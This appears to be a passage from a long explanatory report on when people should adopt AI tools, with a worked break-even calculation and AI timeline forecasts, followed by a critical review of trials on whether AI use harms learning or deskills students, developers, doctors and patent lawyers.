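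Other parts of the skill last longer. Friedrichsen notes that coding agents do well when given clear requirements, a sensible design and enough background, and that programmers have been asking their managers for the same things for decades. People can learn to describe a job clearly without using AI. They can also learn their own field, which they need to know to recognize wrong answers. A lawyer with twenty years' experience who starts using AI next year already has much of what a 22-year-old early adopter lacks.

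Waiting can still go wrong. In the early 1990s, Friedrichsen knew developers who were sure that Windows would never succeed on personal computers. It was unstable and hard to program for, so they kept writing software for DOS and stopped paying attention to Windows. When DOS was obviously finished, they had to start almost from scratch against competitors with years of experience. Friedrichsen thinks they failed because they later missed the points when they needed to add Windows to their work and then to give up DOS, not because they had declined to commit to Windows at once.

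Friedrichsen says the first of those moments is about now for programmers, mainly because of market demand for AI, and thinks it may not have come yet in other fields. Friedrichsen's advice is to learn enough to understand what the tools can do and to ignore the secret recipes. A routine that would fit this advice comes from Miessler (2026), who suggests in *Don't Chase the Latest AI* spending about four hours comparing the options, picking one set of tools and using it in depth, then looking around again roughly every three months unless something major happens.

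### A worked example

A simple calculation shows which of these considerations matters most for a particular person. The numbers in it are illustrative. Someone is deciding whether to start using AI now or in T months. If they start now, they save g hours a month, spend L hours learning and spend u hours a month keeping up with changes. If they wait, they spend M hours learning later, after which they are as good as they would have been. The number of hours they gain by starting now is

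gT − L − uT + M

Suppose someone is choosing between starting now and waiting a year (T = 12). Learning takes 40 hours now but would take only 15 in a year, and keeping up takes 2 hours a month. If AI saves them 8 hours a month, starting now saves 96 hours over the year and avoids 15 hours of learning later, but takes 40 hours of learning and 24 of keeping up. That leaves them 47 hours better off than if they had waited. If AI saves them only 2 hours a month, starting now leaves them 25 hours worse off. The two choices are equal at about 4.1 hours a month.

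The result depends heavily on how much easier the tools become. In the table, a negative number means that waiting is better.

| Hours AI saves a month | Learning later takes 0 hours | Learning later takes 15 hours | Learning later takes 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −40 | −25 | 0 |
| 4 | −16 | −1 | 24 |
| 8 | 32 | 47 | 72 |

If Friedrichsen is right and the tools eventually work without special skill, the first column of results is closest to the truth. If they stay as hard to learn as they are now, the last column applies, and starting makes sense as soon as AI saves more time than keeping up with it takes. Someone who follows Miessler's routine spends about 1.3 hours a month on comparisons instead of 2 on upkeep, which lowers the break-even point in the middle column from 4.1 hours to 3.4.

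People are likely to misjudge g, the number of hours AI would save them each month. Developers in METR's study thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down, so someone who expects to save 8 hours a month might really save 4, which would remove the case for starting now. The length of the wait matters too. With a saving of 8 hours a month, waiting three months instead of twelve would come out 7 hours ahead of starting now, but only if learning had already become as easy as it would be after a year. If learning still took 35 hours, starting now would come out 13 hours ahead.

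So far the late starter loses only time. Now suppose that waiting also brings a 5% chance of missing a promotion worth $5,000 a year for four years. Someone who values their time at $20 an hour would count that $20,000 as 1,000 hours, and a 5% chance of losing it as 50 hours. The formula becomes

gT − L − uT + M + pV

where p is the chance of losing the opportunity for good because of the wait and V is its value in hours. The person who saved only 2 hours a month was 25 hours better off waiting, and is now 25 hours better off starting. AI saves them no more time than they spend keeping up with it, yet they should still start, because their employer prefers people who use it.

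The result reverses at a chance of just 2.5%, and hardly anyone can estimate such a chance that precisely. It is probably well above that for an employee at a company like Shopify, which expects its staff to use AI. For someone whose manager has never mentioned AI, it could be close to zero, and using AI could even hurt them if colleagues think less of people who use it. It is worth asking the manager before spending 40 hours on a course.

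The formula leaves out any effect on the person's own skills. If AI use weakens an ability they need, that loss should be weighed against the 25 hours, and it could be far larger.

### What forecasts of AI progress change

Skill in using AI is valuable only while AI needs people to direct it. How long that will be is in dispute.

People who start later may have very little time to catch up if the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is right. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could have only one of the two. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main new evidence was METR's estimate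 that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a much later date in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil thinks full automation is as likely to come after 2040 as before. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI systems can keep speeding up AI research with a fixed supply of computing power, so that each improvement speeds up the next. Erdil puts the chance of a large acceleration of this kind in the next three years at 10–20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%.

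If the short forecast is right and AI can do office work without direction by the end of 2027, a late starter might never need to learn. Someone who began now would have about a year to recover the 40 hours spent learning. If they saved 8 hours a month and spent 2 on upkeep, they would break even in about seven months. If they saved only 4 hours a month, they would need 20 months, which is longer than they would have. This matches the table's column for learning that takes no time later. The short forecast therefore weakens the case for starting now, because it raises the monthly saving needed to justify it from 4.1 hours to 5.3.

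If full automation comes in 2040, someone who saves 4 hours a month with AI tools and spends 2 keeping up with them would gain about 270 hours over 13 years, after subtracting the time spent learning to use them. Starting a year later would change that total by one hour. The total means little because the tools will change over 13 years, but a year's delay matters less over a long period if the late starter really does catch up.

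A lost job or promotion could still outweigh all of this under either forecast. People who expect rapid automation may want to secure a good position while they can, but it is hard to know which positions will last. In the Hacker News discussion, one programmer who fears automation is trying to become a manager, and another replies that managers may lose their jobs first.

Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no milestone an AI company reaches in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work, though jobs will change radically and people will have to adapt a great deal. If so, skill in using AI could stay valuable after the AI Futures Project's milestones, but people would have to keep relearning it. That would favour those who can learn new tools quickly over those who know one tool well.

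In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, which accompanies its June report, close to six in ten expect AI to be able to do more of their tasks within a year. Those who delegate most to Claude are the most optimistic about their pay and job security. Their optimism may be justified, but programmers and managers are heavily over-represented in the survey, and people who already expected AI to harm their careers might have delegated less to it.

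Planning a career around any one of these forecasts would be risky because they change too quickly. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a leading AI company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the forecasts had barely changed. The sharp revision towards 2027 came less than three months later.

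A few hours spent learning to use AI for a weekly task can save that much time within a month or two, so they are worthwhile under both the AI Futures Project's short forecast and Erdil's longer one. A long course in one product is unlikely to be worthwhile under either. If the short forecast is right, there may be too little time for the course to be worth the effort, and if the longer one is right, the product will probably be unrecognizable well before 2040.

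## What AI use does to learning a new skill

The calculations about when to start left out AI's effect on a person's own skills, which matters most to people who are still learning. In several randomized trials, people who had practised with AI did worse than others once they could no longer use it, but in another they did better.

### Why effort teaches

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well someone does a task while practising it, from learning, which is what that person can still do later and in other conditions. Fan notes that either can improve without the other. Practice often produces more lasting learning when it feels hard because learners have to recall things, check their own work and correct their own mistakes. Psychologists call these obstacles "desirable difficulties". A tool that removes this effort may also reduce how much people learn.

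*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) had 52 developers learn Trio, a package of ready-made code that lets a Python program do several things at once. Half of them used AI. The median developer without AI ran into three errors, and the median developer with AI ran into one. Fixing an error can teach a newcomer what they need to learn about Trio. For example, they may call a function and hand Trio the result, when Trio needs the function itself. The program then stops with an error, and to fix it they have to work out how Trio runs functions.

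Difficulty helps learners only if they can overcome it. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which AI feedback that told them what to change led to far more revision than questions that only prompted them to reflect. Novices often didn't know what to do with the questions.

Work done with AI can look like progress because AI removes obstacles. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available, then alone again. People consistently did better with AI than they did alone afterwards. In the last phase, those who had used AI got 3.42 items right per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. But participants chose whether to ask AI for help, and those who found the puzzles harder may have asked more often.

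### Trials in which AI users learned less

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, which took place in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty maths classes. In each 90-minute session, the teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam on similar problems without help. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, some had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and others had a version of the chatbot that gave hints and withheld the answer.

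Students without AI scored 28 out of 100 in practice. The plain chatbot raised that by 48%, to 42, and the hint-giving tutor by 127%, to about 65. In the exam, students who had practised without AI scored 32, and those who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17% less, or about 27. Despite the higher practice scores, the tutor made no detectable difference to exam scores, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a loss of more than about 3 points.

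Students most often asked the plain chatbot "What is the answer?", and it answered correctly only 51% of the time. Bastani and colleagues therefore checked whether its mistakes had misled students. The mistakes lowered practice scores a lot but exam scores only a little. The estimates imply that roughly two-thirds of the exam loss would have remained if the chatbot had always been right, though this figure is imprecise. The researchers concluded that students learned less mainly because they used the chatbot as a crutch. Today's chatbots rarely get school maths wrong, so they would mislead fewer students, but this also makes copying from them more tempting.

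The students misjudged how the AI had affected their learning. Those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam.

Shen and Tamkin found a larger loss among adults. Their developers all knew Python but had never used the Trio library. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, with or without an AI assistant, and were told to work as fast as they could. Both groups then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Anthropic, which ran the fellowship programme that produced the study, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some developers spent up to 11 minutes interacting with the assistant.

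The 17% loss often quoted for both trials is a percentage of the average score in one and points out of 100 in the other. The Turkish students lost 17% of a low average, which is about 5 points, or 0.2 SDs. The developers lost 15 to 17 points, or 0.74 SDs, but with only 52 developers, any loss from about 0.2 to 1.3 SDs would fit the data.

Both trials tested people straight after practice, but the loss can evidently last longer. André Barcaui gave 120 undergraduates a surprise test 45 days after they had studied. According to Fan, those who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.

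### Fifteen minutes with AI, then none

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked whether people also give up more easily after AI has helped them. They ran three online experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. Some participants worked through a series of problems with a GPT-5 chatbot in a sidebar, and the others worked without AI. Everyone then got the same three final problems, without the chatbot. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on getting answers right.

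In Experiment 1, 354 people worked on fractions. On the final three problems, the AI group solved 57% and the control group 74%. The AI group skipped 20% and the control group 11%.

That gap may come largely from which participants the researchers excluded. To remove people who couldn't do fractions, they excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. But such people in the AI group could pass by copying the chatbot's answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. If those 43 people would have solved a tenth of the final problems, including them would lower the control group's result from 74% to 57%, the same as the AI group's.

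Experiment 2, with 667 people, fixed this. Everyone first tried three easy fraction problems without help, and the researchers used the results to exclude about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples, which disappeared when the chatbot did, in case losing part of the screen was off-putting. The gap shrank to 71% for the AI group against 77% for the control group, or 0.2 SDs. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large (p = 0.019), but it could easily explain the difference in skipping, which was 10% against 7% (p = 0.24). The better-designed experiment on fractions supports the claim that AI users did worse on their own, but offers only weak support for the claim that they gave up more.

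The evidence on giving up is stronger in Experiment 3, which tested reading. Its 201 participants read pairs of short texts and judged, for example, how one text's author would respond to the other. After five questions with AI, people answered 76% of the final three correctly and skipped 8%, compared with 89% and 1% in the control group. The researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts that quickly.

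Five questions can hardly teach an adult much about reading, so the AI group can't have missed much learning. They had probably become less willing to read carefully once the help was gone. Liu and colleagues suggest that after watching AI finish in seconds, people find their own work slow and tiring. They would then be making less effort rather than losing skill, and the effect might wear off quickly. Because the final problems came immediately after the help ended, Liu and colleagues can't tell whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it builds up with daily use.

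Liu's experiments also relied on participants to follow a request not to use other AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, 25% to 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway. If some of Liu's control participants also used AI and kept using it on the final problems, part of the gap would come from cheating.

### A trial in which AI users learned more

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that access to AI improved test scores in an experiment with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. About half were randomly chosen to be allowed AI tools, and proctors watched both groups. Everyone then took a test without help. The control group got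 56.3% right, and access to AI raised that by 7.2 percentage points. On an unannounced test a week later, the AI group still scored 3.9 percentage points above the control group's average of 50%.

About 30% of the students with access to AI never used it, so the gain for those who did was probably larger, at an estimated 10.4 points on the first test. But students in the AI group broke the rules of that test more often. Leaving out everyone who admitted doing so cuts the immediate gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations.

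The later gain is cleaner evidence because nobody broke the rules in the second session. But it is less certain, since a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time if AI made no difference. The AI group also wrote better unaided essays in that session, by 0.24 standard deviations, with similar uncertainty.

Unlike the Turkish students, the AI group had a realistic idea of AI's effect. On average, they guessed that it had raised their second test score by 3 points, while the control group thought it would have raised theirs by 25.5.

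Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments that gave learners AI and then tested them without it, and found an average gain of 0.19 SDs (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Many experiments in this field test tutors designed for teaching, so the average may overstate the benefit of the ordinary chatbots that most people use. Fan also cites a review of trials in maths education that found signs of substantial publication bias, meaning that studies with disappointing results were less likely to be published.

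### Why the trials disagree

Contractor and Reyes emphasize study time. Their students had a fixed period and nearly all used most of it, so AI could change how they studied but hardly how long. At home, many students use AI to finish sooner. The researchers cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which the harm to exam scores was concentrated among AI users who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as students without AI scored as well as those students.

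Time can't be the whole explanation. Shen and Tamkin's two groups spent about 23 and 25 minutes on their programs, yet the AI group learned much less. In Turkey, all the classes had sessions of the same length.

A more promising explanation is whether AI did the part of the work that people needed to practise:

| Trial | What AI could do for the learner | What the test measured | Effect of AI access on the unaided score (SDs) |
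|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | Solve maths problems | Solving similar problems | −0.2 |
| Shen and Tamkin | Write and fix code | Understanding and debugging such code | −0.74 |
| Liu and colleagues, Experiment 2 | Solve fractions | Solving fractions | −0.20 |
| Liu and colleagues, Experiment 3 | Answer reading questions | Answering reading questions | −0.42 |
| Contractor and Reyes, first test | Explain a topic and draft an essay | Knowing facts and concepts | +0.28 |

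A student who has AI solve ten fraction problems gets no practice at them, but one who has it draft a paragraph about carbon capture can spend the time saved reading about the topic and be better prepared for questions on it. This fits what the Middlebury students did. Those with AI spent a smaller share of their time on writing and a larger share on reading and searching.

Participants' goals also differed. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and every correct answer on a test earned them a ticket in a prize draw. Shen and Tamkin told developers to finish quickly. In Turkey, marks for practice counted towards students' grades, so they benefited immediately from copying an answer. Anyone under pressure to hand in work quickly, at school or in a first job, has the same incentive to copy.

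These trials didn't vary the time, the task and the incentives separately, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The effects on reading in Experiment 3 probably reflect motivation more than missed practice.

### Are explanations safe and answers harmful?

Many people have drawn a simpler lesson, which is that AI is fine for learners as long as they ask it to explain. The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* puts it in a headline. It comes from the screen recordings of Shen and Tamkin's AI group, which the researchers sorted into six patterns of use:

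| How developers used AI | Developers | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |

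The differences are large, but the groups are tiny. The developers who asked AI only about concepts scored about the same as those who had no AI, so asking may have prevented a loss in learning, but it produced no extra learning that the quiz could detect. The two highest scorers had AI write the code before they asked about it, which contradicts the idea that getting the answer prevents learning.

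The Middlebury results are similarly mixed. Students who had AI explain things and do some of the writing were 0.28 SDs ahead of the control group a week later, and students who only worked through the material with it were 0.24 SDs ahead. Those who had AI do the work were 0.24 SDs behind, but there were only about six of them, so even the direction of that result is uncertain. The clearest change was in their essays. Graders rated these 1.5 SDs above the control group's when AI had helped write them, but slightly below a week later, when AI hadn't helped.

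A bigger problem is that all these people chose how to use AI. Liu and colleagues asked the AI group in Experiment 2 how they had used the chatbot. Sixty-one percent said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Another 27% had asked for hints or clarification and solved 76%. The remaining 12% said they hadn't used the chatbot, and they solved 89%. The control group solved 77%.

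Answers may look harmful and hints harmless because different kinds of people asked for them. The 37 people who ignored the chatbot scored 12 points higher than the control group, which also worked without AI, so using AI can't explain the difference. They were probably more able or more determined, even though all the groups had done about equally well on the three easy fractions at the start. If that short test missed this difference, it could also have missed differences between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

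The control group's results imply that the people who used the chatbot would have solved about 75% of the final problems if they had never had it. At least two accounts fit that figure:

- People who asked for hints would have solved 76% anyway, and people who asked for answers 75%. In that case hints did no harm, and asking for answers cost 10 points.
- People who asked for hints were stronger to begin with and would have solved 83%, and people who asked for answers 72%. In that case both groups lost 7 points, and the kind of help made no difference.

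Choosing between these accounts requires experiments that randomly assign people to different kinds of help. Contractor and Reyes found six in which learners had the same AI tool, but some were steered towards using it as a tutor. In four, this raised later unaided scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. In the other two, it made no detectable difference to learning. In one of those two, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the tool, but their exam scores didn't rise.

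The Turkish trial is one of the four, but besides giving hints, its tutor chatbot had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, which the other chatbot lacked. The hints may therefore not explain all of the difference in students' results.

There is also evidence that explanations can teach people who didn't seek them out. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people working on maths problems to get help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Only ChatGPT's help produced a significant gain over no help. This suggests that good explanations are better than no help, but it doesn't show that they are better than answers.

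AI explanations can also leave learners too little to work out for themselves. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites experiments in which people who learned from a language model's summaries gained shallower knowledge than people who searched the web, because the model had put the information together for them. Someone who follows a clear explanation of compound interest may be unable to calculate it the next day.

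So the kind of help probably does matter, but the popular rule for judging it is based on the wording of the request. Fan distinguishes the help a tool offers from the mental work a person does, and notes that people can use hints passively or check a complete answer actively. Imagine two students who ask for and receive the same worked solution. One copies it out, while the other covers it up, tries the problem again and compares the results, and so gets practice that the first student doesn't.

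### Learning over months and years

Most of these trials lasted less than an hour, while people take months or years to learn a trade. AI companies have records that cover such periods, but those two students' chat records would look identical. The same limit applies to an Anthropic analysis that Fan cites, which classified about 47% of 574,740 student conversations as direct requests with minimal engagement. To overcome it, Fan proposes linking users' records, with their permission, to tests taken without AI, and randomly varying whether the tool gives them answers, hints or feedback.

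Learning platforms with built-in tests are more informative. Fan describes one with 3.2 million recorded interactions. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve, and their scores rose on unsupervised tests but fell on supervised ones. Other things changed over the same period, so ChatGPT may not be the only cause. But a general decline in ability wouldn't explain why the unsupervised scores rose.

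Yao followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a programming practice and contest website. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so looked for possible signs of it: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick rounds of fixing errors. Among most users, those whose practice fitted this pattern more strongly after ChatGPT's release improved more slowly. Fitting the pattern one standard deviation more strongly was associated with about 18 fewer rating points, or 6% of the average gain.

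The link was weaker, and not statistically significant, among users who had reached two elite competitions that ban AI in both qualifying rounds and finals. Among recent entrants to one of them, those whose practice had shifted further towards the pattern were on higher-scoring teams, though this result was borderline (p = 0.055). Yao suggests that some programmers let AI replace their practice while others use it to practise better, and that the qualifying rounds keep out the first group.

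However, the pattern is an uncertain sign of AI use. Programmers who choose easy problems would also solve more of them at the first attempt and improve slowly. Talented programmers who are getting better would also solve more at the first attempt, and then do well in the finals, without AI. Yao found a weaker link with team scores among people who started before AI tools existed, which is evidence against talent being the full explanation. But the shift towards the pattern didn't closely match the timing of either GitHub Copilot's or ChatGPT's release.

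There is less evidence from workplaces. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer-support agents who used an AI assistant. During outages of the assistant, the agents still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. They may have learned from its suggestions, but they had also gained experience in the meantime.

In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, which Yao also describes, senior lawyers who had drafted with AI did better than the control group on a later task without it. Junior lawyers gained nothing on average, but their scores were more often either good or poor. The researchers interpret this to mean that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

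## Whether existing skills decline with AI use

Experienced doctors and accountants have already done the practice that a beginner might skip, but they can still lose a skill if they stop using it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. Few researchers have measured whether this loss happens, and the two closest studies, both of doctors, reached different results.

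### How a skill could fade

Practice helps people retain a skill as well as learn it. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues) therefore predicts that people who hand a kind of mental work entirely to AI will get worse at it, but suggests that those who stay involved can limit the loss.

Cash and colleagues are less worried about basic abilities such as working memory and attention, which underlie many different skills. People who train on memory tasks get better at those tasks but hardly at anything else. Since extra practice barely raises basic abilities, losing practice may not lower them much either. In that case, a lawyer who stopped drafting contracts would get worse at drafting them but no worse at following an argument. Schooling does seem to raise basic abilities a little, so they leave open whether decades of AI use, or use in early childhood, could reduce these abilities.

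People can also perform worse without having forgotten anything. Someone who expects a tool to catch problems may look less carefully, and may keep doing so when working without it. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes an experiment in which people watching videos from inside the bowel moved their eyes less when AI was marking suspicious growths. A person might break this habit within days, but would need practice to rebuild a forgotten skill.

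### When weaker skill leads to more reliance

Deskilling could feed on itself. Someone who uses AI more practises less, so their own work gets worse, and the AI then looks even better by comparison. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, turned this loop into a mathematical model. Let s be a person's skill and a the AI's, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and let r be the share of tasks the person gives to the AI. In the simplest case, where disuse weakens skill as strongly as practice builds it, the equations are

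Change in s = s(1 − s)(1 − s − r)

Change in r = k × r(1 − r)[(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

The number k sets how quickly the person's habits adjust, and the factors s(1 − s) and r(1 − r) only keep both quantities between 0 and 1. The signs of the remaining terms determine whether each quantity rises or falls. Skill rises while s + r is below 1 and falls while it is above 1. Reliance rises when the AI is better than the person and falls when it is worse.

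For example, a translator with a skill of 0.7 who gives 30% of the work to AI initially stays at the same skill level, because 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. Whether they then improve or decline depends only on the AI's skill. If the AI's skill is 0.6, the translator notices that their own translations are better, delegates less, practises more and eventually reaches full skill. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the translator delegates more, practises less and gets worse, which makes the AI look even better by comparison, and this continues until the translator has no skill left.

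A translator who keeps delegating 30%, however good the AI gets, stays at 0.7. The spiral comes from basing how much to delegate on the quality of the results, which most people would consider sensible.

Huang and Vishnoi did not fit their model to data, and its extreme results come from its assumptions. Skill can fall to zero because they assume that an unused skill eventually disappears, though few people forget everything they knew. They also assume that anyone who practises alone for long enough becomes perfect and so overtakes the AI. Heavy users in the model therefore end up producing worse work than people without AI, even if their work improves at first. This prediction does not hold for tasks at which AI will stay better than most people, though heavy users would still lose unassisted skill. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) built a broader model of AI and human intelligence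 in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, and also treat lasting decline as an open question.

### What happened to doctors who used AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking suspected growths on the live video. This AI is an image detector, not a chatbot. The doctor still steers the camera, decides what each mark means and removes the growth, so the skill at risk is mainly spotting growths.

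*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a detector in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the detector was on. The study compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the detector was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed doctors at three Norwegian clinics who worked without AI, then with it, then without it again.

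| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Procedures compared | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013, of which 1,739 with AI |
| Timing of the later unassisted procedures | In between procedures with AI | After the clinics had taken the AI away |
| What counted as a find | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one growth of 5 mm or more, as estimated by the doctor |
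| Finds without AI, before and after | 28.4% → 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% → 27.2%; inexperienced: 31.9% → 36.3% |

The Polish fall of 6 percentage points has a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But because the researchers compared two periods, anything else that changed between them could have caused it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have hurried, and Zhou points out that the study lacks data on how long they spent withdrawing the camera, when they do most of the inspection.

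The patients also changed. In the second period they were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The fall was about as large after adjusting for age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. Even with the detector on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had it. This difference is small enough to be chance. It could also be that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, which is a simpler explanation than the doctors looking so much less carefully that AI couldn't make up for it.

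With only 19 doctors, a few can strongly affect the result. The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could easily be chance. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if some of those rates had been high partly by luck.

Critics cited by Margondai and colleagues doubt that the doctors lost skill, because other measures did not fall significantly. But one of those measures, the average number of adenomas per procedure, fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is in line with the main result but less certain. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed the same, but they are rare, and the study was too small to rule out a substantial change in how many the doctors found.

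The Norwegian study is larger and was planned in advance, but it can't rule out deskilling either. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from roughly a 5-point fall to a 2-point rise, so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one would fit the data. Individual results varied widely, with three of the six finding fewer growths at the end and three finding more. The detector hadn't helped this group, who found growths in 26.7% of patients while using it. Pedersen and colleagues suspect that some experienced doctors disliked the tool and made little use of it. If so, those doctors had little reason to lose skill because of it.

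On average, the inexperienced doctors' last phase took place about 17 months after their first. They should have improved over that period anyway, which could hide a loss caused by AI, and there was no comparison group that worked without AI throughout. Three of the seven doctors also did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The group's apparent rise from 31.9% to 36.3% almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each procedure, so the study doesn't show a lasting benefit from the AI either.

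The measures also differ. Norwegian doctors estimated each growth's size by eye and left out those under 5 mm, so the study could have missed a decline in spotting the smallest growths.

Both results could be correct. When researchers measured their unassisted work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would fit a lapse in attention better than a forgotten skill, especially since the Polish doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience and the change took only three months.

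A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors for about three years and found that their detection without AI did not decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring, but Pedersen and colleagues caution that the doctors may have improved with experience over so long a period. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that the research does not establish how large or lasting any harm from reliance is. A better test would be to randomly assign some experienced doctors to use AI for a year and others to work without it, then compare how both groups perform without AI on the same kinds of patients.

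### Accountants and patent lawyers

Office workers use tools that take over more of the job than a colonoscopy detector does. Lenharo describes a study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila of accountants whose software had automated some of their work for more than a decade. When the software was gone, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The software was not AI, but the case shows that experienced professionals can lose a skill through years of disuse. The experiments on AI have all covered much shorter periods.

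The best experiment on office work so far is the three-month one with patent lawyers that Yao describes. Using AI helped seniors' later unaided work but not, on average, juniors'. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) randomly gave an AI drafting tool to some of 133 lawyers at 11 American firms. Independent lawyers who didn't know who had used AI rated the assisted drafts 0.34 standard deviations higher after 10 days and 0.38 higher after 90, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*.

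A Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), describes an experiment with 133 patent lawyers that ended with everyone reviewing and correcting a patent draft without AI. It reports that senior lawyers who had used AI earlier in the experiment scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on this review than seniors who hadn't. AI had improved drafts by juniors, who had less than seven years' experience, more than drafts by seniors, but the juniors' larger gain didn't carry over to the review.

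The seniors' result makes sense if working with AI meant reading and correcting its drafts, which is practice at reviewing. The result is weaker evidence about their ability to write a patent from scratch, which they may have practised less. An experienced lawyer could improve at reviewing while getting worse at writing from scratch.

The contrast between seniors and juniors is less certain than it looks, because only 24 juniors did the final review, seven of them in the group without AI. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), the trial's registered plan, called for giving the tool to about twice as many lawyers as would go without it, which is one reason for the imbalance. With groups of 17 and 7, the margin of error is roughly 0.9 standard deviations either way, so the juniors could have gained as much as the seniors or lost a good deal. Forty-two of the 133 lawyers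 did not complete the full experiment. Google paid for the trial and supplied the tool, and six of the seven researchers work there.

Based on the results, Autor told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, that people early in their careers "need to beware of the illusion of competence". A junior worker whose drafts have visibly improved has little reason to suspect that their own ability has not improved too.

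### Calculators, satellite navigation and cockpits

People had the same worry about earlier tools, and it proved right for some and wrong for others. Margondai and colleagues summarize the research.

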